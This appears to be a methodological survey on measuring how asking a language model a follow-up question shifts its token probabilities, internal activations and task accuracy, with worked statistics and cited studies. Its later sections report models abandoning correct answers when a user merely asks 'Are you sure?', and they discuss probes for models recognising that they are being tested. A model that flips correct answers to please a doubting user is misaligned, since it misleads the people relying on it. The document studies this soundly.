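Suppose the model opens with "Wait" 30% of the time in Q and 10% of the time in U, and otherwise opens with "So". Suppose also that the distribution of continuations after each opening is the same in both branches. The first token then contributes 0.154 nats to the sequence KL, and every later token contributes zero. If "Wait" leads to answer A 20% of the time and "So" leads to it 70% of the time, A falls from 65% in U to 55% in Q, and the KL between the final answers is only 0.021 nats. The KL between final answers cannot exceed the sequence KL, because the text determines the answer, but a large sequence KL may come entirely from changes in wording.

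### Estimating sequence KL

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so experimenters estimate sequence KL from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared several ways to do this. They gave the same prompt to two models, a small GPT-2 model before and after they trained it to write positive film reviews. A branch comparison uses one model with two contexts instead, but the formulas are the same.

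Plain Monte Carlo samples texts from Q and averages their scores. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though KL cannot. A widely used alternative, which Schulman proposed in 2020, adds u(y)/q(y) − 1 to each score. This term averages zero, so in theory the estimate remains unbiased, and it can no longer be negative. The estimate's variance can be enormous, however, because the ratio becomes very large when a text is much more likely in U than in Q. Multiplying the added term by a weight estimated from a pilot sample brings the variance under control.

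Amini and colleagues prefer Rao-Blackwellization, a method based on the chain rule. The experimenter still samples texts from Q, but at each position computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. The estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never has higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. It adds little computation because the model already computes every token's probability. The results below come from 512 prompts, with one sampled text per prompt in each estimate.

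| Estimator | Can it be negative? | Average estimate ± standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Yes | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Schulman's correction, full weight | No | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Schulman's correction, estimated weight | Yes | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | No | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

Amini and colleagues attribute the low average in the second row to numerical instability. The drop from 0.16 to 0.11 halves the variance, which is about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give.

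The advantage could matter more when the branches are similar. For small differences, the variance of a single text's score is roughly twice the KL. If the true sequence KL is 0.03 nats, one score has a standard deviation of about 0.24, eight times the KL, and plain Monte Carlo would need nearly 7,000 texts to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the KL. For any estimator, the sampling temperature must match the temperature used to compute the probabilities. If the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, the KL is infinite whenever a token is possible in Q but excluded in U.

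### The same shift on two scales

Log-odds and probabilities can rank the same two effects in opposite orders.

| A's probability in U | A's probability in Q | Change in probability | Log-odds shift | KL(Q\|\|U), A against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.995 | −0.4 points | −1.61 | 0.004 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | −12 points | −0.49 | 0.029 |

The change in the first row is more than three times as large in log-odds but only one-thirtieth as large in probability. A user would have to run the model about 250 times to see one additional answer other than A. For a small shift, the change in probability is about p(1 − p) times the change in log-odds. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.001 when p is 0.999.

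Both scales are valid. Log-odds show how far the model's scores moved, which is informative about its processing even when the answer is unlikely to change, while probabilities show how much its behaviour changed. A few near-certain items can dominate an average log-odds shift, so a paper that reports one should also give the average change in probability and the starting probabilities.

### Saturated answers

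Near-certain answers may be common. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tests a language model for a pattern found in human surveys. Swapping the order of two questions often changes people's answers, but the probability that the two answers disagree stays about the same. Kang asked the model one question, read the probabilities of its two possible answers, and created two branches, each with one of those answers written into the conversation as the model's own. Kang then asked the second question in both branches and repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order. The results do not measure a questioning effect, because the branches differ in an earlier answer and not in whether the model was asked about its reasoning, but the readings are the same kind used to compare questioned and unquestioned branches.

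The set-up passed every technical check. Each label was a single token, and at most about 2 parts in 10 million of the probability fell outside the two labels. But the answers were nearly deterministic. Kang had decided in advance to call a question pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the measured positions. By this rule, 17 of 18 pairs were saturated when the model answered directly, and 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. With a threshold of 0.95, the counts were 18 of 18 and 7 of 8.

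The model remained sensitive to context even when its answers were saturated. For one pair, the difference in the probability of disagreement between the two orders went from −0.01 to −1.00 when Kang switched to the survey-respondent instructions, so near-certain answers had reversed completely. In a branch comparison, saturated items could also show either almost no change in probability or a complete reversal, with little in between. An average over such items would reflect how many reversed more than the size of a typical shift. Kang tested only one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and does not claim that other models behave the same way.

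An experimenter can apply Kang's rule to U before looking at Q, report the share of saturated items, and analyse the rest separately. Using both branches to choose the items would be a mistake, because it could remove the very items the question affected. Raising the temperature would not help, because it divides the log-odds of any two tokens by the same number in both branches, which spreads out the probabilities without adding information about the shift.

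### Swapping the option labels

According to earlier work reviewed in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), models also favour certain option letters regardless of content, and experiments traced this bias to the letter tokens, not the order of the options. Kang presented each lettered item twice, with the two labels swapped the second time. For 4 of 13 items, swapping the labels changed the verdict on whether the model followed the human pattern. In the most extreme case, the difference in disagreement was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 is far from both.

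A constant preference for the letter A cancels out of a log-odds shift, because it adds the same amount to A's log-odds in Q and U. It still affects the change in probability, which depends on the starting log-odds as well as the shift. The problem is more serious if the question itself changes the preference for a letter. For example, a reply that keeps mentioning "option A" might make the token "A" more likely whatever A stands for.

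Exchanging the labels separates the two effects. Suppose an item has two options, X and Y. In version 1, X carries the label A; in version 2, it carries the label B. Let d₁ and d₂ be the shifts in the log-odds of the letter A over the letter B in each version. If the effects on content and on letters add up, then

effect on content X = (d₁ − d₂)/2
effect on letter A = (d₁ + d₂)/2

With d₁ = −0.8 and d₂ = −0.2, questioning moves the model away from X by 0.3 and away from the letter A by 0.5. An experimenter who ran only version 1 would attribute the whole 0.8 to the content. The experimenter has to swap the labels before the fork point. If the shared prefix contains reasoning about "option A", relabelling the options afterwards makes that reasoning false, so each version needs its own prefix.

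### When the next token is not the answer

The most probable letter is not always the answer the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models. On opinion questions, they differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% of the time for the largest. Some responses began with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Changing the prompt also easily shifted the first token. When the prompt contained a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", the largest model's most probable letter was C for about 85% of questions, although its written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt.

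These models are old, and newer results vary widely. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the most probable answer matched the written one in 98.8% to 99.9% of cases for two versions of OLMo-2. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of items, but an OLMo model did so for as few as 58%. One reason is that the ratings were numbers, which a model writes piece by piece, and the most probable first piece may not belong to the most probable number. Agreement depends on the answer format as well as the model, so a match rate from one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

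A mismatch matters more if it differs between the branches. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) suggests that it can, based on experiments that edited such reasons. Shifts in probability and counts of changed answers had the same sign in all six comparisons of what the edit said, but they diverged in four of six comparisons of where it appeared. Neither high starting probabilities nor the margin over the strongest competitor explained the divergence.

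A questioned branch carries an additional risk because it contains one more request that the model could be answering at the next token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* describes a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice item, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked for a forecast on a five-point scale. At the position where the experimenter would read the forecast, the most probable token was A, because the model was answering the quoted item. Deleting the quoted instruction removed the problem in all three Qwen3 models tested.

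*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with reading a model's answer from its next token. The token may not be an option at all, or it may only look like one, as the first "A" does in "A possible answer could be C". Starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase such as "The correct option is:" reduced both problems. With such a phrase, the measured accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with no change to the model. The phrase must be identical in Q and U. The experimenter should also let the model write its answer on a sample of items and report how often it matches the next-token answer in each branch, since a lower match rate in Q could look like an effect of questioning.

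### Numerical noise

The probabilities for a fixed text can vary slightly between runs, because rounding can depend on which other prompts the hardware is processing at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running identical prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts. For about 90% of the leading tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but for about 1% the range reached 5 percentage points.

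Numerical noise changed logits by a similar amount at every probability level, but it changed probabilities mainly between 0.1 and 0.9. Dropping saturated items therefore leaves the items whose probabilities are most affected by it. The noise increased with the number of prompts processed together and was similar across four types of processor and across models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

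Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how large the effect can be at a single token. They ran the same inputs on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and in another they were almost equal, at 46.64% and 46.65%. That is a log-odds shift of about 0.12, a quarter of the shift in the running example, with no change to the text. The example comes from a position where the runs went on to diverge, so its shift is probably larger than average. Storing and adding numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation in the answers but used more memory. As a compromise, they also propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

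Batching can also create a systematic difference, because Q is often longer than U and may be batched with different prompts. Kang avoided this by processing each text separately and sharing no stored computations between branches. When that is too slow, the experimenter should mix the branches within each batch and run U several times under the conditions that vary in the experiment. The spread among those runs is the noise floor, and a smaller shift on a single item is not evidence of an effect. Repeating U under exactly the same conditions may give identical results and make the noise floor appear to be zero.

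### Testing the shift over items

A shift well above this floor is real for that item and that text, and needs no significance test. To test whether questioning usually has such an effect, the experimenter averages over replies and label versions to get one shift, dᵢ, for each item, then tests whether the mean of these shifts differs from zero. The sample size is the number of items, and tokens, replies and repeated passes do not add to it.

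With n items, the paired t-statistic is the average shift divided by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the shifts. For instance, 50 items with an average shift of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.60 give a standard error of 0.085, a t-statistic of −2.4 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.03. If a few near-certain items have very large shifts, a bootstrap is a useful check on this interval. The experimenter draws 50 items at random with replacement, computes their average shift, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

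Two different contexts almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the true KL is above zero for practically every item, and a test against zero would give a significant result even if the question had no special effect. The experimenter can instead build a second unquestioned branch with a different control exchange. For each item, the KL between the two unquestioned branches measures how much an ordinary change of context shifts the model's probabilities. Subtracting it from the KL between Q and U gives a difference that can be positive or negative, so the same paired test applies.

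## Activation differences at matched positions

Next-token probabilities come from the last step of the model's computation. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can also look at earlier steps, where a question may leave a trace that the probabilities don't show. The experimenter picks a layer and a position that plays the same role in both branches, such as the token that opens the next reply, records the residual stream there, and subtracts:

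d = h_Q − h_U

Both h and d are vectors, usually with several thousand entries. Researchers often record h just after a layer has finished. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes that the vector at that point is the full state that the next layer receives, not only what one layer added. That study of arithmetic stops before the final layers, where the vector at the last token is expected to point mostly towards the answer token. A difference measured there would largely repeat the logit shift.

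### Three summaries of the difference

Experimenters usually summarize the difference d with one number: its norm (length), the cosine similarity of the two original vectors, or the change in a probe score. A probe here is a unit vector v trained to represent a concept, and the probe score is the projection h · v.

A made-up residual stream with three entries shows how much these summaries can differ. Let h_U = (100, 3, 0) and h_Q = (100, 0, 4), so d = (0, −3, 4).

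| Summary | Calculation | Value here | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the difference | ‖d‖ | 5 | How far the activations moved | Which way they moved |
| Cosine similarity | h_Q · h_U / (‖h_Q‖ ‖h_U‖) | 0.999 | Whether the two vectors point the same way | Changes in small entries when one entry is huge |
| Change in probe score | d · v | −3 for v = (0, 1, 0) | Movement towards or away from one concept | Movement in every other direction |

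The norm has no natural scale, so a difference of 5 could be large in one model and trivial in another. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the average norm of the residual stream grew 3.1-fold over five layers of GPT-J and 8.8-fold over five layers of a Llama model, and at each layer it was at least 4.8 times larger in GPT-J than in Llama. Dividing by ‖h_U‖ helps, but the norm, like KL, is above zero for almost any change of text. It therefore needs the same baseline as KL, a second unquestioned branch with a different control exchange.

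Averaging the difference vectors over items before taking the norm shows how consistent their directions are. If questioning moves the activations in the same direction for every item, the norm of the average vector equals the average norm. If the directions are unrelated, the norm of the average vector is only about 1/√n of the average norm, where n is the number of items, or about a tenth with 100 items.

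A few large entries can easily dominate cosine similarity. In the example, the cosine is 0.999 but would be zero without the first entry. Real models have such entries. For example, Martorell and Bianchi report that Gemma 3 models concentrate much of their activation variance in a single coordinate. A single token can also dominate. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when activations were averaged over all tokens, one early token outweighed the rest, giving cosines of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random pairs. Subtracting the average activation over items from both vectors before computing the cosine reduces the problem.

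A probe score is the easiest summary to interpret, but it measures only one direction. The change in score between branches equals ‖d‖ times the cosine between d and v. For v = (0, 0.8, 0.6), the score is 2.4 in both branches of the example, although the activations differ by a distance of 5. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the question had no effect on the activations.

### Finding the same position in both branches

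Suppose the shared prefix has 400 tokens and the question and reply add 60. The user's next message starts at token 401 in an empty U and at token 461 in Q, so token 480 in one branch would be unrelated to token 480 in the other. Experimenters therefore match positions by role. The markers that a chat template places around each message are convenient because they appear in every conversation. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses them for this reason, in models that generate text differently. The matched tokens should also be identical. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the identity of the token being read contributes to how similar two activations are in early layers.

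Even then, the added text moves the matched token farther from everything before the fork point. Most current models use the distance between tokens, so 60 extra tokens could shift the activations regardless of their content. A control exchange of equal length removes this difference in distance, provided the experimenter measures length in tokens from the model's own tokenizer, not in words.

The message just before the matched token is a larger problem, because a token that opens a reply depends heavily on the latest request. Giving both branches identical later text avoids this. Lampinen, Li and colleagues did this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave Gemma 3 27B the same yes-or-no questions after different conversations, with "Yes" or "No" already filled in as the answer, and read the residual stream at that answer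 token. Because the answer was fixed, the model's choice of reply could not affect the reading.

Activations averaged over a whole reply are not comparable with activations at a single token, because the token that opens a message has its own typical activations and averaging smooths out variation. Averages over two different replies also differ because the replies contain different words. To compare averages, an experimenter can feed the same reply to both branches and average over the same tokens in each.

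An average of activation differences should leave out the shared prefix. Activations there are identical in Q and U, so including them dilutes the difference. The first token distorts the average most because its activations can be far larger than those of other tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measured how a model's layers build on one another, and controlling for the first token reversed the sign of its result for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

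The pre-fork check also catches mistakes in matching positions. After the fork, the difference should stay at zero until the first token where the inserted messages differ. If a nonzero difference appears earlier even though the prefixes match, the experimenter has miscounted the positions.

### What a probe measures

Researchers often build a probe by collecting activations on two sets of texts that differ in the concept, then subtracting one set's average from the other's. The resulting direction also reflects any other differences between the sets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) limits these by using 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and differing only in the wording that suggests a test or ordinary use.

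Answer format is a common confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell test prompts from ordinary user requests. The test prompts were mostly multiple-choice items and structured problems, while the requests were free-form. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, and it recognized none of the tests written in a conversational format. A probe trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized all the conversational tests. A questioned branch often requires an unusual answer format, such as a single digit, so a probe used on it needs training examples of both classes in that format.

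A probe also depends on the wording of its training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 probes for one concept. Two probes built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while probes built from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's ability to separate the two kinds of prompt ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would take at least nine wordings. A branch comparison uses one model and may need fewer, but an experimenter would still have to build probes from several wordings and report the shift in each to show whether the result depends on the wording.

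What a probe measures can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained a direction to separate true answers from false ones, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. False answers then scored as true, and true answers as false. They retrained the direction with opposite-day examples included, but in a conversation about the model's consciousness it still reversed on questions about that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. A question about the model's reasoning, which these conversations did not include, could have a similar effect. A changed score in Q might then mean either that the model's state changed or that the direction no longer represents the same thing. Testing the probe in both branches on items with known answers helps distinguish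 these explanations, but a probe can pass on general items, as it did on the science questions, and still fail on the topic of the conversation.

### The experiment by Martorell and Bianchi

The most direct evidence that questioning shifts activations comes from Martorell and Bianchi. They tested eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, and the other forty were meant to bring out a particular state, such as boredom. After each turn, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate a state from 0 to 9 and output only the number. They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each.

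They trained four probes per model, for wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, such as one calling for a happy tone and one for a sad tone. The probe is the difference between the average activations under the two prompts, with each coordinate divided by its variance so that a few highly variable coordinates don't dominate. Without this division, the probes for Gemma failed or pointed the wrong way over whole ranges of layers. For each probe, they used the layer that best separated 40 short held-out texts.

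Two tests supported the probes. In the first, the researchers steered the model by adding the probe direction to its activations as it wrote. A second model then judged which response in a pair sounded happier, more interested, and so on, and it chose the one steered that way in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept. In the second, the researchers told the model to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, removed the instruction, and read the probe over the new response. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

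The main comparisons use four readouts of each probe. The table gives associations in standard deviations (SD) of the rating per SD of the probe score, averaged over models. Each range covers the four concepts.

| Readout | Where the probe is read | Association with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Average over the model's response, before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start | Token that opens the same response | 0.02 to 0.14 |
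| Post | Token that opens the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Next | Token that opens the following response, in the original conversation without the question | −0.02 to 0.04 |

Start provides a single-token comparison for Post, since Prior is an average. Start is only weakly associated with the rating, which shows that reading a single token does not explain the stronger association at Post.

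They measured how far the question displaced each state as

displacement = (mean of Post − mean of Next) / SD of Next

The median absolute displacement was 3.1 SD both after a question about the model's state and after the question about the length of its last response. Individual values ranged from 0.2 SD for the 3-billion-parameter Llama's impulsivity score to 9.4 SD for Qwen's interest score. On average, scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell and the score for impulsivity rose, although focus rose in the three largest Gemma models. These displacements are in SD of Next scores. Post scores typically had a fifth of that spread, so the displacements would be about five times larger in SD of Post.

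The scores of consecutive responses without a question between them, Start and Next, had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between Post and Next was only 0.12 after the question about a state and 0.15 after the question about length. Adding the same amount to every score would not have changed the correlation, so the question also removed much of what distinguished one conversation from another.

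The associations in the table come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same conversation. For the rating r of model m on topic k at turn t, Martorell and Bianchi fitted

r = β₀ₘ + β₁ₘ log t + β₂ₘ z + uₘₖ + vₘₖ log t + wₖ + ε

where z is the standardized probe score and β₂ₘ is the association of interest. The terms u and v give each conversation its own level and its own drift over the turns, w captures what the models share on a topic, and ε is the remaining error. The turn terms matter because ratings rose over the conversations while the Prior scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Without the turn terms, 11 of the 32 associations at Prior were significantly negative and only 7 significantly positive. With them, 13 were positive and 2 negative.

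Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the variance in the rating at Prior and 8.4% at Post. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the question displaces the state and that the rating mostly reflects the displaced state.

### How much of the displacement is due to the question

Post and Next also differ in what the model is about to write, which is a digit at Post and a few sentences at Next. Part of the 3.1 SD must reflect this difference, and several of Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest that a large part does. They asked six kinds of question in the same format, about the model's state, the length and formality of its last response, how it had felt while writing, and how the assistant and the user seemed. The median displacement was between 2.8 and 3.1 SD for all six, and for each concept the average direction was the same across the questions. The small spread of the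 Post scores also fits this explanation, because every Post reading follows nearly the same words. They trained their probes on ordinary prose, so Devbunova's finding that format can drive a probe's scores applies here.

The question about length is a good control for emotional content, but it has the same format and interrupts the conversation in the same way, so it can't separate the effects of format and interruption from the effect of asking. A design with four messages could separate them. Two messages would ask about the model's state or reasoning, one requiring a digit and the other a sentence. The other two would use the same formats to ask about something unrelated to the model, such as how many legs a spider has. If the two digit requests shifted the probe readings equally and the two sentence requests barely shifted them, the format would be responsible.

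The topic of the question had some effect. The Post score was more strongly associated with the rating of the model's state after the question about that state (0.09 to 0.33) than after the question about length (0.01 to 0.07). However, the rating comes from the probabilities at the same token where Post is read, so the probe may be picking up the number the model is about to write as well as the state, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. The association was also not very specific, since the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

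Steering provides causal evidence that avoids some of these problems. Pushing the activations along a probe throughout the conversation and the question moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, steering only the text before the question barely changed the rating, except for focus, where it had 29% of the full effect. Steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the full effect. In that model, the rating seems to depend mainly on activations from the question onwards.

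The earlier state may persist even when the reading is displaced. The activations before the question are unchanged, and the model can still attend to them. Across conversations, the correlation between rating and Post score grew from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 over the last four turns. Martorell and Bianchi take this as a sign that what came before still has an influence.

### Measuring a lasting effect

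Because Martorell and Bianchi removed each question before the next turn, their experiment shows nothing about whether the displacement lasts. A branch comparison could measure this using the same conversations. After the third turn, say, Q receives a rating question and its answer, and U receives a control exchange of equal length that also ends in a digit. Both branches then receive the original turns four to ten, word for word. For each later response, j turns after the insertion, the experimenter computes

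effectⱼ = score in Q − score in U

at the opening token and as an average over the response. Plotting the effect against j would show how quickly it fades. Adding an empty U would show whether the control exchange itself has a lasting effect.

When the answer is a single digit, the experimenter can calculate the average without sampling error by running the later text after each of the ten digits and weighting the results by the digits' probabilities. In the original experiment, the ten digits received 99.9% of the probability on average.

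Questioning could have a lasting effect by changing the model's replies, which might then change its later activations. Fixed text excludes this effect. Letting the model write its own replies would include it, but would also add sampling noise and differences in wording. Fixed text is still a reasonable first test, because Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes in the model's representations whether it had taken part in a conversation or they had replayed one written elsewhere.

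### Testing over items, layers and probes

Like logits, activations on fixed text have no sampling noise, so the sample is the set of items. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, the independent units are the 100 topics, not the 8,000 responses. They accounted for this in their bootstrap intervals for the displacement by resampling whole topics and keeping every turn of each. In a branch comparison, the experimenter averages the change in probe score over the matched positions within each item, then applies the same paired test as for log-odds shifts.

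The experimenter should choose the layer on separate items before comparing Q with U, because picking the layer with the largest shift and testing it on the same items exaggerates the effect. Even a layer chosen on separate items can be arbitrary, since many layers perform almost equally well. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Reporting the shift at every layer, with the chosen one marked, shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

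Four probes read at 32 layers give 128 tests, of which about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Martorell and Bianchi used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/m, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Another option is a permutation test that repeatedly swaps the labels Q and U in randomly chosen items, recomputes the mean shift for every probe at every layer, and records the largest standardized value. An observed shift is significant if its standardized value exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each swap must apply to all of an item's layers and probes at once to preserve the strong correlation between neighbouring layers.

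A significant shift along a probe may have little to do with its concept, because a change of context moves activations in many directions. Shifts along random directions are the usual comparison, but they are easy to exceed. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the projection of d onto a random direction is typically only 1/64 of the norm of d, while a trained direction tends to lie where activations vary most. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a trained direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance and random ones for less than 0.3% on average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its random control has this weakness and that it used only one random draw.

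*SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering methods, adds two stricter comparisons. The first uses random directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The second uses probes rebuilt from the original training pairs after reversing the sign of randomly chosen pairs. This keeps the data and the method but is meant to remove the concept. The rebuilt probes can still partly align with the real one, so they may make a real effect look less specific than it is.

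For each comparison direction, the experimenter computes the same change from U to Q, in units of that direction's spread. Martorell and Bianchi used 20 random directions to check their steering results in two models. The probe beat all 20 for three of the four concepts in one model and for one of the four in the other. They did not use random directions to check the displacement, so it is unclear how unusual a shift of 3.1 SD is.

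## Downstream task accuracy and changed answers

A question can shift a model's activations or token probabilities without affecting how well it performs tasks. To measure any change in task accuracy, the experimenter has the model complete the same tasks in both branches, marks the answers and compares the scores. However, marking records only whether each answer is right or wrong, and the overall score can stay the same while many individual answers change.

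### Scoring both branches

The experimenter scores the final answer the model gives after the fork. If the model has not yet answered at the fork point, as in the running example, the first answers from the two branches are directly comparable. In many published experiments, the model has already answered before the follow-up question. The fair comparison is then between two second answers, one after the question and one after a plain request to answer again.

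Responses in Q may also be harder to mark. When Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers to classification tasks in *Are You Sure?*, they could extract an answer from more than 95% of first responses but only 82% of responses to a challenge, mostly because the models restated the task without choosing an option. An extra turn asking for the final answer raised the share of usable conversations to 97%. The shared request for a final answer serves the same purpose in a branch comparison. The experimenter can count any answer that is still unreadable as incorrect and report the number in each branch.

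One run per branch is enough for the test below, though several resamples per task make the estimate more precise.

### The two-by-two table and McNemar's test

Suppose an experimenter runs 500 tasks once in each branch, with these invented results:

| | Correct in Q | Incorrect in Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in U | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Incorrect in U | 18 | 132 | 150 |
| Total | 338 | 162 | 500 |

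Accuracy is 70.0% in U and 67.6% in Q. If b is the number of tasks correct only in Q, c the number correct only in U, and N the number of tasks, the questioning effect is

(b − c)/N = (18 − 30)/500 = −2.4 percentage points

Only the 48 discordant pairs contribute to this difference. The same −2.4 points could come from 12 losses and no gains, or from 112 losses and 100 gains, which are very different effects. A report should therefore give both counts as well as the difference.

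*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) follows this practice. Claude Opus 5 rejected 50% of 40 flawed mechanics problems under one prompt and 47.5% under a second, but its verdict changed on 11 problems, 6 in one direction and 5 in the other. The overall rates also hide opposite differences for the two types of problem. The rejection rate under the first prompt was 20 points higher for beams and 15 points lower for disks, though neither difference was significant with only 20 problems of each type.

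McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs lean to one side more than chance would explain. If questioning has no effect on accuracy, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. In 48 tosses, the expected count is 24 on each side, with a standard deviation of √48/2, or 3.46. The observed 30 is 1.73 standard deviations above that. The formula gives the same value:

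z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = −12/√48 = −1.73

The two-sided p-value is 0.083. This uses a normal approximation, which is less reliable when there are few discordant pairs. The exact form adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. With n = b + c,

p = 2 × Σₖ C(n, k)/2ⁿ, for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. For 18 and 30, the exact p-value is 0.111.

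Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against the exact test because it is too cautious. They calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test's actual rate averaged 2.0%, so it misses more real effects than it needs to. They recommend either the ordinary test, whose rate sometimes exceeded 5% but never 5.4%, or a "mid-p" version, whose rate stayed below 5%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.085 here. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the ordinary test but switches to mid-p when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs. The experimenter should choose the version before seeing the results.

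An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N

or −5.1 to +0.3 points. The data are compatible with a loss of five points and with no loss at all. Showing that questioning does no meaningful harm would take an equivalence test, not merely a p-value above 0.05.

To detect an effect d with 80% power, when a share D of the pairs is discordant, the experimenter needs about

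N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²)/d²

tasks. With D = 0.096 and d = −0.024, that is about 1,300. If only half as many pairs were discordant and the effect were the same, about 650 would be enough, so a pilot run to estimate D is worthwhile.

Some of the 48 disagreements may come from sampling rather than questioning, because two runs of U also disagree on some tasks when the model samples its answers. To claim that questioning produces both gains and losses, the experimenter has to show that Q and U disagree more often than two runs of U do.

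### Experiments that challenge an answer

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from experiments that cast doubt on an answer instead of asking how the model reached it. The usual design goes back to the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues. They gave ten models seven classification tasks, challenged each answer with one of five messages, and recorded whether the model confirmed or changed it. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge, and was 8 points for "Are you sure?" and 23 points for "I don't think so, are you sure?"

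*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit overlap with training data. The table shows the results for "Are you sure?". A repair is a wrong answer that became right, and a loss is a right answer that became wrong. The p-values come from applying McNemar's exact test to the published counts.

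| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Repairs | Losses | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 | 9 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 | 6 | 0.24 |

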